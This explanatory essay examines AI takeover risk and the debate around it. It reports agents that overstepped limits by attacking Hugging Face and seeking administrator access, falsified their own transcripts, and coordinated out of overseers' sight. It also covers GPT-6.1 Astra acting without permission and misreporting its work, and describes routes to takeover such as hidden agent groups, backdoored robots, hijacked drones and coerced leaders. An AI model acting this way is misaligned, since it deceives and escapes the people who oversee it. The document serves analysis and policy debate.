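The UK institute's results for Astra were also less favourable. In a simulation with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off, an early version of Astra carried out an attack that nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI. The figures count only completed attacks, so a more capable model may do worse without being more willing to break the rules, though a completed attack would harm its target either way.

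### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had done worse than its predecessor in two unnamed safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. In some tests it carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

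Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The phrase suggests that the model fell somewhat short of a standard, not that it tried to escape.

Jain also described a trade-off that makes these problems hard to remove. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Customers want this because an agent that stops at the first obstacle is of little use. But the same persistence can lead an agent to bypass an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose. Cotra makes a similar point about the July agents, which OpenAI had trained to keep trying even when a task looked impossible.

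OpenAI shelved the model because its tests found a problem, which is evidence against the idea that companies will release anything they can sell. The tests do not protect the company itself in the same way, because its staff have to run a model to find out that it is unsafe.

### A warning, or a badly designed experiment?

Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, considers it a warning. About six months earlier, known cases of cheating typically involved one agent altering a test or looking up an answer. In July, more than 1,000 agents cooperated on projects that lasted for days, and some falsified their own transcripts. Platformer quotes her view that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She means that another increase of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try to keep a hidden group of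 copies running inside an AI company. The figure is not her estimate of the probability of a takeover.

She expects the best agents to be capable of this within six months, by about the end of February 2027. The hidden group could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company delegated more of its work to AI, the group might gain control of how the next models were built. Whether it could then overcome armed forces is a separate question.

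The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks this kind of language misleads people. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, he describes an agent as a fairly simple program running in a loop. It prompts a language model for the next step, carries out that step, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats. He argues that a company that chains thousands of these steps together without supervision should expect the result to drift from what anyone intended. He blames OpenAI for running the experiment, and wants regulators to make companies liable for the damage their agents do.

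Newport also distrusts the agents' written reasoning, the source of the most alarming quotations. Studies have found that a model's stated reasons may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Models have learned from many stories about rebellious machines, so they may imitate those stories when a prompt refers to them as AI.

This is a good reason to be careful with the figures on motives, but it doesn't explain what the agents did. The attack took place, and at least 96 transcripts contain falsified entries, whatever the agents wrote about their reasons. One of Newport's readers added that describing agents as having goals helps predict what they do. For example, if they had not expected the scorer to check their methods, they would probably have submitted their answers on the first day.

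Newport's original post treated the swarm as a standard technique in which one agent divides its work among helpers. On 1 September he added a correction acknowledging that the agents had been running independently. He noted that OpenAI had reportedly tuned the model to cooperate, which makes the message board less surprising but doesn't reduce the danger, because companies will keep training agents to cooperate as long as customers find it useful.

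The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Newport agrees that the system was dangerous, and a system can be misaligned without malice. The accounts differ mainly on what will happen next. Better experiments should largely prevent another attack if impossible tasks and poor supervision caused this one, but they will only delay it if such conduct increases as systems become more capable.

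The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems were not capable enough to cause a loss of control. It appeared in February, before the attack, and its authors might now see stronger signs of danger. Still, two of the agents' failures fit the report's judgement. They did not find a general way to fool the scorer in the period the investigators studied, and they misunderstood the test they were trying to cheat.

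### What evidence would separate the two accounts?

The incidents show that agents sometimes break rules they have recognised, that they can cooperate without permission, and that their operators may find out late. None of this establishes that any agent has a lasting aim to gain power; the July agents sought access to help them pass a test.

Some agents appeared to sacrifice themselves by agreeing to experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, in order to gain information for the others, but many of them thought they had already failed. One reasoned that its prospects were "already near zero". The agent that had invented one of these experiments declined to run a riskier version itself when its turn came, because it estimated the risk to its own task at more than 10%.

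A group can pursue a project for longer than any of its members. Cotra said in her Dwarkesh Podcast interview that agents based on a different model found the old messages on 19 July and finished the earlier agents' work. Grace argued in 2022 that humans are powerful less because of individual intelligence than because they share discoveries and build on them. She saw this as a reason to doubt that one clever machine could overpower humanity, but a shared message board gives many machines some of the same advantage.

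Researchers could test the competing explanations by repeating the experiment in a properly sealed environment and changing one condition at a time. They could give every agent a task it can complete, tell the agents truthfully how the scoring works, or use a model that was not trained to cooperate. Newport's account would look much stronger if the misconduct nearly disappeared, while Cotra's would look much stronger if agents with solvable tasks still gathered access they did not need or kept it after finishing their work. A few agents with solvable tasks did join the July message board, but too little is known about them to decide between the two explanations.

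METR has called for investigations into similar questions. According to The Decoder, it wants independent researchers to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The July investigation did not cover either question, or the week after 13 July, when agents gained administrator access inside OpenAI. Records from that week could show whether the agents used that access only to improve their scores or also to keep themselves running.

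## Could AI systems overcome an army?

AI agents that can break into a company are still far from able to defeat an army. Ajeya Cotra describes one way they might gain comparable power, in which a hidden group of agents takes control of an AI company. She writes that governments and armed forces may by then depend fully on the company's models, which would let the group "seize hard power", the ability to compel others by physical force.

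Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, disputes that step in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*. He takes escaped agents and hacked companies seriously but doubts that they are early signs of AI overthrowing governments by force. To do that, AI would have to want power, which the July attack does not establish. It would also have to be physically able to defeat or deter armed forces, and people would have to be careless enough to give it the opportunity. He thinks it would have to take over existing weapons, build new ones, persuade or frighten people into not resisting, or combine these approaches.

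### Three hundred million copies

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of humanity if it tried. He set aside whether it would try. He thought that systems about as capable as people would be enough, because there could be so many of them. Other writers had focused on a superintelligence that invents overpowering weapons or manipulates people at will.

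His estimate relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for:

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

It could equally run 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent computers to run more copies. Karnofsky compares them to a huge group of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

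The inputs are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their being exact. If each copy took ten times as much computing, there would still be 30 million copies. The comparison with soldiers is weaker, because a copy of a program can't guard a bridge. The copies would be more like a very large office staff. Copies of one model may also share the same blind spots. In July, for example, hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist.

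The copies would also have to trust one another, because an agent that joins a revolt needs some assurance that the others won't report it. Methods that let AI systems verify each other's intentions would probably also help people verify those intentions. Karnofsky assumes coordination, so his argument is about what AI systems could do if they united, not whether they would. The July message board is some evidence that agents can cooperate without such assurances, at least when they face the same problem and nobody is watching.

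### Taking over the weapons people have built

A misaligned AI system could capture a battalion's armed drones only if the army had bought drones that software can launch, steer and fire. It would also have to reach the network that controls them, get its commands accepted as genuine, and stop nearby soldiers from pulling out the batteries. After the first attack, a person or machine would have to recharge and rearm the drones.

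Such a plan would fail at the start against most military equipment. The US armed forces have more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad, in some 80 countries and territories. They operate thousands of combat aircraft, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. Steckler writes that this equipment is generally under physical guard, operated by people and disconnected from the internet. As one company commander among hundreds, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and guns. He thinks a swarm of agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

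Most drones sold as "AI-enabled" still need people. Someone has to switch on a small attack drone by hand, and a crew has to load a larger one onto a catapult. The AI on board is usually a narrow program for a task such as keeping the drone on course, so it cannot plan a revolt.

Replacing all this equipment would take a long time. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the country's nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. The Pentagon's priority AI projects have also started slowly. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations and has not commented on the projects' status.

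Malicious code can reach equipment that is kept off the internet. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian centrifuges on a network with no internet connection, probably after somebody carried it in on a USB drive. A technician installing an update can infect a tank in the same way. The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves towards autonomous warfare* describes military planners' concern about manipulation and data poisoning, which means tampering with the examples an AI system learns from. But Stuxnet took a great deal of preparation to damage one kind of machine. To disable a whole army, an attacker would need to repeat that preparation for hundreds of kinds, many of which still work with the electronics switched off.

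A misaligned system might do better to deceive the crews than to replace them. When a gunner fires at coordinates on a screen, whoever controls the screen strongly influences what the gun hits. A system that ran targeting and supply could hide an approaching force, send ammunition to the wrong depot or label friendly troops as hostile. GovAI's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military*, a summary of Steckler's earlier research, notes that AI already has a growing role in decision support and intelligence analysis.

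Deception of this kind could do terrible damage. It would probably not defeat an army on its own, because the troops would notice that their screens were wrong and go back to radios, maps and their own eyes, though they would do this badly if they had stopped practising. The misaligned system would still need a force of its own to exploit the confusion.

### Does every purchase make it easier?

Omar Khursheed and Alex Turner argued in August 2026 that armed forces may lower this barrier themselves through ordinary procurement. An AI would need extraordinary ability to defeat an army whose weapons all have human crews. Each time the army buys a weapon that software can operate, the ability required falls a little. A government could therefore hand its army over to AI without ever deciding to, by choosing the better drone each time.

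They also argued that secrecy would hide early failures. Hugging Face disclosed the attack against it, and outside researchers published an investigation. But if a group of military drones ignored an order to return during a classified exercise, perhaps a few dozen people would know. Another service could buy the same software a month later without hearing about the failure.

Steckler's evidence mainly concerns the speed of the trend that Khursheed and Turner describe. Slow procurement makes a takeover of this kind unlikely in the next few years, but it does not reverse the trend. Much also depends on what the army buys. A thousand autonomous drones stored in crates without batteries add little to the danger, but a hundred on charging pads, ready to launch on a command from the network, add a lot.

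There are already signs of this shift. On 6 July 2026, a group of Russian drones attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Moffett (2026) reports in *Faster, not wiser* that the drones were completely beyond their operators' control and relied on AI to reach their target. They had learned from their training data to attack fuel canisters. One miscalculated its path and exploded near people running for shelter, killing three. Moffett calls the attack the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians.

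People chose to launch those drones and could decline to launch more, so the attack was far from a takeover. But nobody could recall the drones once they were flying, which weakens the general claim that people operate the equipment. Some military writers would delegate much more to machines. War Room (2024), the online journal of the US Army War College, ran a series about an "empowered military AI" that makes lethal decisions on its own, and suggested that advanced AI taps into primal human fears.

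Steckler's inventory may also overstate how much an AI would have to capture. Some coup plotters have seized countries with only a few battalions because the other units stayed in their barracks. But soldiers often stay out of a coup because they think the plotters have already won, or because they don't much mind who governs. If machines attacked everyone, soldiers would have a far stronger reason to fight.

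### Building an army from scratch

An AI that could not capture an arsenal might try to build one. Steckler says it could construct its own automated factories, take control of existing ones, or persuade enough people to make the weapons.

The difficulty is getting through the early stages without being stopped. The first factory is slow, needs parts from elsewhere and is in a known location. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a post on LessWrong, describes this as the period when a country under AI control would be most vulnerable to attack from outside. The construction would therefore have to be fast and, at first, hidden. According to the post, it would probably include humanoid robots, mainly because they could operate machinery designed for people.

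Current robots are poorly suited to this work. In May 2026 the San Francisco company Foundation released a video of its humanoid robot, Phantom, loading a mortar. Duncan (2026) notes in *Killer robots are on the horizon* that the robot moves gingerly. A promotional video shows that a robot can do a task at least once, but not that it can work all day in mud or repair another robot.

Drones are much further along. Russia and Ukraine build millions of them a year, which shows how quickly an industry can grow in wartime. But that industry still depends on human workers and imported parts. An AI that took over an American drone factory would still need Chinese batteries and rare earth minerals. A small attack drone destroys itself when it strikes, so a force of them would need constant resupply. Drones are also far better at killing soldiers than at searching buildings or running power stations.

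An invented example illustrates how long a robot workforce might take to build. Suppose a manufacturer makes 10,000 capable robots in its first year and doubles output every year. The total would pass 2 million, roughly the number of US troops, during the eighth year. If it instead made 5,000 in the first six months and doubled output every six months, the total would pass 2 million in a little over four years. Robots that built other robots might multiply even faster, but mines, chip factories and power stations would have to keep up.

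Either timetable would give people years to notice the factories, but they might not be alarmed. If the robots were selling well, governments and investors would welcome the growth. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could help people manufacture large numbers of robots containing backdoors, hidden ways for the systems to take control later. Since only the code would need to be hidden, the defence would depend on inspecting software, which is much harder than spotting a secret factory.

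With some weapons, an AI would not need an army. Karnofsky mentions biological weapons, which could kill huge numbers of people. But an AI that killed most people before it could replace their labour would threaten its own survival.

### Electricity, chips and people to fix them

An AI runs on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and repairs. Suppose each of Karnofsky's 300 million AI copies needs 100 watts, an invented but plausible figure. Together they would draw 30 gigawatts, about the output of 30 large nuclear reactors. Data centres on that scale need huge buildings and power lines, which are easy to find. Without public electricity, a data centre stops once its backup generators run out of fuel, while an army can keep fighting for some time on stored fuel.

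Karnofsky doubts that being able to switch AI systems off should reassure us much. The systems could recruit people through money, threats or deception and have them rent property and servers. Such an "AI headquarters" would look like an ordinary business to the authorities. The systems could also stay on a company's own servers and send it false evidence that they were working on its projects. At 100 watts each, a million copies would draw 100 megawatts, so they would fit in one large data centre, and there are many of those.

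The July attack makes this concern harder to dismiss. OpenAI owned the computers and could have stopped the agents at any time, but it didn't realise they were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended. People can also be reluctant to switch off machines they need. If hospitals and banks used the same data centre, a government would have to weigh the damage from closing it against a threat it might not fully understand.

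An AI system in hiding would still need its hardware maintained. Chips fail, and data centres need technicians to replace them. The most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, from factories that rely on machines made by a single Dutch company, ASML. Power stations need fuel, spare parts and crews. If human industry collapsed, a surviving group of robots with a few solar panels might keep some chips running for a while, but it would probably run out of replacement parts long before it could make its own.

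This is a strong argument against a sudden attack that wipes people out while machines still depend on them, but a weaker one against coercion. During the Second World War, factories in occupied Europe kept producing for Germany, although many of the workers hated the occupiers. An AI with enough leverage could likewise rely on people to keep the power stations running, since they would need the electricity too.

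### Getting people to stand down

An AI might therefore find it more useful to stop an army from fighting than to destroy it. Steckler describes how it could threaten, extort or cajole political and military leaders until they ordered their forces to stand down. It could also gain control of something so dangerous, such as the American nuclear arsenal, that resistance seemed too risky.

The order would work only if the troops obeyed it. A president who suddenly told the army to ignore an attack would face questions from generals, ministers and allies, and some units might fight anyway. Refusals to obey orders have defeated coups, and they would help here too. An AI could forge messages to make the order look routine, but thousands of officers could compare what they had heard.

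The plan would also have to work in many countries. According to the LessWrong post on robotic infrastructure, different systems of government would call for different methods. A secret adviser to the ruler might be enough in North Korea, while the United States would require an elected puppet. Coordinating such schemes would be hard, and a pause after the first success could give other AI systems time to take over other countries. There might then be several competing AI-run states.

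Karnofsky replies that AI could make itself safe without defeating anybody. Many small countries would lose a war against a great power but could do enough damage that nobody wants to start one. An AI headquarters with weapons and human supporters might be protected in the same way, especially if governments disagreed about how dangerous it was. This seems more achievable than worldwide conquest. Deterring attacks on its own territory would not give the AI power over anyone else's, so this would fall well short of a takeover, but the danger is that the AI could use the time to grow.

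Steckler's list leaves out the possibility of turning human armies against one another. Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* that the technology world was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real danger between nuclear powers. A misaligned system could deliberately try to provoke a war between such powers by feeding each side false warnings about the other. But a nuclear war would destroy power grids and chip factories, so this would be a last resort for any system trying to keep running.

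### Do the obstacles compound?

Steckler accepts that any single obstacle could be overcome. His main claim is that the worst outcomes are improbable by default because they would require so many unlikely events to happen together. This is right for any one plan whose steps must all succeed. To capture the battalion's drones, for example, an AI has to reach the network, issue commands and keep the soldiers away, and the attempt fails if any of these steps does.

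But an AI would not have to overcome the obstacles on every route, because one that persuaded an army to stand down would not also need to build one. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that classic analyses of the risk assume AI powerful enough to succeed "very easily, via a wide variety of paths". Karnofsky also expects AI systems to mix methods, for instance by deceiving a company long enough to recruit allies who can then threaten officials. Steckler himself allows for combined methods. We can therefore learn little from the number of obstacles on his list until we know which of them a particular plan would have to overcome.

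A single cause could also remove several of the obstacles at once. An AI that was very good at deceiving people could fool its developers, the inspectors of a drone factory and a president. A total war would push armed forces to buy autonomous weapons, shorten the weapons' testing and expand robot factories. Treating the obstacles as independent would then make a takeover look less likely than it is.

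Human reactions would make a takeover harder. If an attempt to seize one country's drones failed, armies elsewhere would disconnect theirs, which would also spoil later attempts. Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* argues that many such scenarios are oversimplified like films, with fewer characters and simpler plots than real history. It rejects the weaker objection that the scenarios sound like science fiction, since talking computers once did too. The charge of oversimplification fits takeover stories in which rival companies, foreign governments and ordinary soldiers do almost nothing.

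Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares AI systems to rebels who avoid hopeless attacks and wait until they can rise together. The comparison only partly supports him, because governments often defeat rebellions and many rebels move too early. The July agents also acted nothing like patient conspirators, since they attacked another company over a test score and left more than 70,000 messages and files behind.

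A takeover in the next few years would therefore be very difficult, because an AI would have to overcome human crews, the limited abilities of robots and its own dependence on human industry all at once. It would be much easier if people had already, for their own reasons, given AI systems control of weapons and automated the factories.

### Obstacles that would last

Some of these obstacles would hinder any attacker, including a hostile country. Others exist only because of how armed forces are equipped and organised today.

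| Obstacle | Does it depend on how armed forces work today? | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Crews launch and operate most weapons | Yes | Buying weapons that software can launch and fire |
| Most equipment is off the internet | Yes | Linking weapons to battle networks, or infected updates |
| Armed forces change slowly | Yes | A major war |
| Fighting requires fuel, parts and repairs | No | Robots that can do the work, or people willing or forced to do it |
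| Many independent countries can resist | No | Widespread use of the same AI model |
| People adapt after a surprise | No | Loss of the skills and equipment needed to work without AI |

Even a much stronger side can defeat an army and still struggle to control the population. In 2003 the United States and its allies took Baghdad in about three weeks, then spent years fighting an insurgency. An AI might need fewer occupiers if it could monitor every phone and camera, but it would still need some way to act on what it saw. It might also aim only to stop people from interfering, not to govern them. That would take less force, but the AI would still need enough to protect its data centres and everything that supplies them.

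Governments could preserve some of the temporary obstacles. They could require a person to fit the battery before an armed drone can fly, keep launch controls on a separate network, and buy the software that inspects weapons and the software that runs them from different suppliers. Steckler expects that many measures against the more immediate dangers of poorly controlled military AI would also reduce the risk of a takeover. However, a drone that needs a soldier to fit its battery takes longer to launch and keeps the soldier closer to the fighting, and armed forces buy autonomous weapons largely to avoid both problems.

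## Are the warnings self-interested or a distraction?

Most outsiders can't judge how close AI is to overcoming such obstacles, so they depend partly on what insiders tell them. Many insiders work for, or own shares in, companies that sell AI. Critics accuse them of profiting from the fear they spread, or of drawing attention away from people whom AI already harms. These charges are separate, because even a sincere warning can be a distraction. Nor does a warning have to be false because it is self-serving.

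### What a company could gain from fear

A warning that AI could overpower humanity also implies that the product is extraordinarily capable. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle work emails. When he wrote this in October, OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* gives a projected valuation of $2 trillion for Anthropic. Investors will pay that much only if they expect the technology to transform the economy, and talk of extinction encourages that expectation.

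Fear could also benefit large AI companies politically. If governments decided that advanced AI was too dangerous for most people to handle, they might license a few large companies and ban the free models that compete with them. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them.

Critics on the left have made the charge for years. In 2023 Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told futurezone (*Eine KI, die die Menschheit ausrottet*) that warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton were implicit advertising, which made the systems look more powerful and served only the companies that control them. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls such warnings "criti-hype", meaning criticism that both feeds on hype and adds to it. He doesn't doubt that Coxon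 and Hubinger are sincere, but he thinks the fear gives AI companies a reason to keep building, since their staff can say that less careful people would otherwise build such systems first.

In September 2026 the conservative outlet The Daily Wire called Coxon's resignation "an op" that would help Anthropic eliminate its competitors through regulation. Its evidence was that officials at three advocacy groups had shared his posts within 15 minutes, and that a fund advising an Anthropic investor had supported those groups or their affiliates. Coxon denied on Fox News that he had coordinated with anyone. The shared funding and quick reposts might point to a campaign by people who want AI slowed down, but they don't show that Anthropic planned it. In the same commentary, The Daily Wire argued that the concerns deserved to be taken seriously whatever the motives behind them.

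The critics disagree about what the companies want. The Daily Wire argues that the warnings are meant to bring about regulation. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, thinks they distract from it, because the companies really fear "regulation today". Both could be right if a company welcomed rules on future superintelligence while resisting rules on privacy or competition now. But the charge of self-interest is hard to test if supporting regulation and opposing it both count as proof.

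### Who has paid for warning?

The theory that the warnings are advertising explains claims about AI's power better than it explains admissions about problems controlling it. A customer may be impressed to hear that a model is very good at hacking, but not that it misreports its own work, as OpenAI admitted when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence is also unlikely to reassure buyers. Anthropic also lost business with the Pentagon by insisting on limits for military use.

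Asking for regulation is also risky for Anthropic, because the company doesn't get to choose the law. After Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, which would hurt Anthropic along with its rivals. The company may be betting that Congress will settle for something milder. It is promoting its own draft bill, and Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* complains that under that bill, regulators could block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

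*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Scott Alexander, 2026) gives the fullest reply to the charge of self-interest. Alexander points out that Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said publicly that he hoped competing developers could be made to cooperate on safety. An adviser he had hired then proposed a coalition of AI developers to avoid an arms race. The adviser recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how it would help the company raise money. This history is strong evidence that Amodei didn't invent the fear to sell Claude, though he could still benefit from it now.

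Others have warned at some cost to themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions too. The Daily Wire replies that nobody outside knows how much OpenAI stock Coxon still holds, so it is uncertain how much he gave up. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking their own industry to slow down. Signing with so many colleagues is less risky than resigning, but it still puts some of their future earnings at risk.

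Academics have less to gain from AI companies' share prices. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them at universities, in which 72% wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority. He also says that neither Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. That is wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023, though he left before campaigning full-time.

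People who dismiss the danger can have interests too. Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's highest award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Whittaker leads a privacy organisation, so it is unsurprising that surveillance is one of her main concerns. She has also suffered for a warning of her own. According to Fast Company, Google pushed her out in 2019, partly because she had organised employees against its work on Project Maven.

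### What a motive can and can't show

A motive matters because it affects how much we learn from hearing somebody's warning. Suppose you start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. If it is real, a company will warn about it 90% of the time. But because warnings attract investors, the company will also warn 60% of the time when there is no danger. Once you have heard the warning, the chance that the danger is real is:

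(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

The warning has barely changed your mind. A warning from an employee who will lose money by speaking out would change it more. If she would warn 30% of the time when the danger is real and 5% of the time when it isn't, the same calculation gives a 40% chance that the danger is real.

If the company would be equally likely to warn whether or not the danger is real, your estimate of the danger should stay at 10%. Showing that a warning is self-interested can therefore remove a reason to believe in the danger, but it isn't evidence against the danger.

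These numbers are invented, and 40% is probably too generous for a case like Coxon's. Giving up money shows that somebody believes what he says, but not that he is right. AI researchers also read the same essays and work in the same few offices, so they may share a mistake, which makes agreement among ten of them weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent witnesses.

Evidence that outsiders can check matters more than anyone's motive. Hugging Face was the victim of the July attack and disclosed it, so we don't need to trust OpenAI to know that it happened. The claim that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research requires much more trust, because outsiders can't see much of the evidence. Seymour's best argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives either. He says that a language model has no goals of its own, and that people who predict a revolt mistake a convenient description of its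 behaviour for a real cause. The July attack revived the dispute over this argument.

### Does talk of takeover crowd out other harms?

Attention, money and legislators' time are limited, so devoting them to a future takeover might leave less for people whom AI is harming now. Whittaker told the BBC in October 2026 that the fear of AI turning on humanity has no scientific basis, and that careless use is the more immediate danger. In El Mostrador's *Meredith Whittaker* (2026), a Spanish version of the interview, her example is a CNN report that a chatbot used by American intelligence invented information about a Chinese ship carrying nuclear material, which allegedly led the United States to prepare a military response.

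She also blames Maven and outdated intelligence for the American strike on the Iranian school, and says she and her colleagues warned of exactly this in 2017. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The military had not published the findings of its investigation when she spoke.

Other critics point to surveillance, biased decisions and lost jobs. El Louadi (2025) adds in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the public may come to accept these harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, and found many bold claims with little support. Few of the papers considered politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. This is a fair criticism of that literature, but the search covered only articles in two academic databases and ended in September 2024, so it missed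 most of the company tests and outside investigations that now provide the best evidence.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best direct test of the distraction charge. Its three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, had 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

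The headlines about survival made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than a catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many hypotheses tested, the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The third experiment was larger and found no such drop, so the result was probably due to chance.

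The experiments had people read five headlines once, which is very different from reading about extinction for months. They also didn't measure effects on institutions. Voters can worry about two things at once, but a foundation can't spend the same money on both alignment research and people wrongly accused by an algorithm. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and treats the question of funding, expertise and regulation as open.

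The limited evidence on institutions leans against the charge that the warnings distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that the charge is largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown while talk of existential risk increased. But AI itself became far more prominent over that period, so present harms might have received even more attention without the competition. California offers a small example of present harms still getting attention. Bareis and colleagues cite critics who said that a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks pulled the American debate towards speculative threats. The governor vetoed it but signed other AI laws the same year, including some on deepfakes.

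Many people also share both groups of concerns. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models and described AI as a profound risk to humanity. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study based on interviews with experts who signed it, found that many were far more worried about present problems. A later study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked 272 experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of the experts picked, followed by the centralisation of power, which 23.5% picked. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so this is far from a consensus. Neither of the top two belongs clearly to one side of the dispute. Whittaker objects to a few companies holding too much power, and that concentration would also make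 an AI-enabled seizure of power easier.

### Arguing from the nearer danger

Steckler thinks people who worry about AI takeover would achieve more by focusing on poorly controlled AI in the armed forces, which is already dangerous. Policymakers and national security officials will listen to warnings about a targeting system that fails, but they are likely to dismiss warnings about machines overthrowing governments. If those officials restored the staff that the Pentagon cut from its testing office, the testers could catch a program that mislabels schools and might also catch one that ignores orders.

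Some research on public opinion supports him. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they know the problem well but also have a strategy to defend. They wrote before Coxon's post, which The Daily Wire says received more than 150 million views. That shows extinction can attract attention, though viewing a post takes only a second and doesn't commit anyone to further action.

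Steckler's advice has limits, because some remedies don't overlap. Better testing of weapons would not reveal a group of agents hiding inside an AI company. Opponents can also accuse someone of hiding her real purpose if they discover that she fears a takeover but speaks only about targeting errors. She can avoid that by stating both concerns, starting with the one her audience can already see.

### Who has been right so far?

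Doubters have made confident mistakes. In January 2017, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, told the Pentagon in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* that most computer scientists thought claims of an existential threat "at best uninformed". The report argued that these fears concerned artificial general intelligence, the attempt to build machines that can perform any intellectual task, which was then a small area of research. It said that deep learning, the method behind that decade's advances, might affect this area "only modestly". That judgement of deep learning was badly wrong, because the general-purpose models of 2026 are products of it.

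Other parts of the report have aged better. JASON warned that deep learning was weak on reliability and hard to verify, which is still a problem for military AI. It also quoted a panel of researchers who found no machines with lasting goals of their own and expected none soon. Even the July attack doesn't clearly contradict the panel. But JASON was too optimistic about self-driving cars. It wrote that policy was already holding them back more than technology was, yet nine years later Waymo's cars still need remote help.

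Hinton made a similar mistake in 2016, when he predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete within about five years. The Daily Wire notes that there are now more radiologists than ever. The software became very good at reading scans, roughly as he expected. But cheaper scans let hospitals do more of them, and Hinton has admitted he didn't properly understand the rest of the job.

More recent doubts have a mixed record. In November 2025 El Louadi argued that progress was slowing, partly because annual gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This is weak evidence, since scores can't keep rising 16 points a year on a test with a maximum of 100, and time horizons kept growing quickly that year. El Louadi also wrote that nobody had seen AI keep improving itself without people. That still appears to be true, although METR's findings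 at Anthropic suggest that AI now speeds up the work of the people who improve it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts on the future of AI, says its panel underestimated progress.

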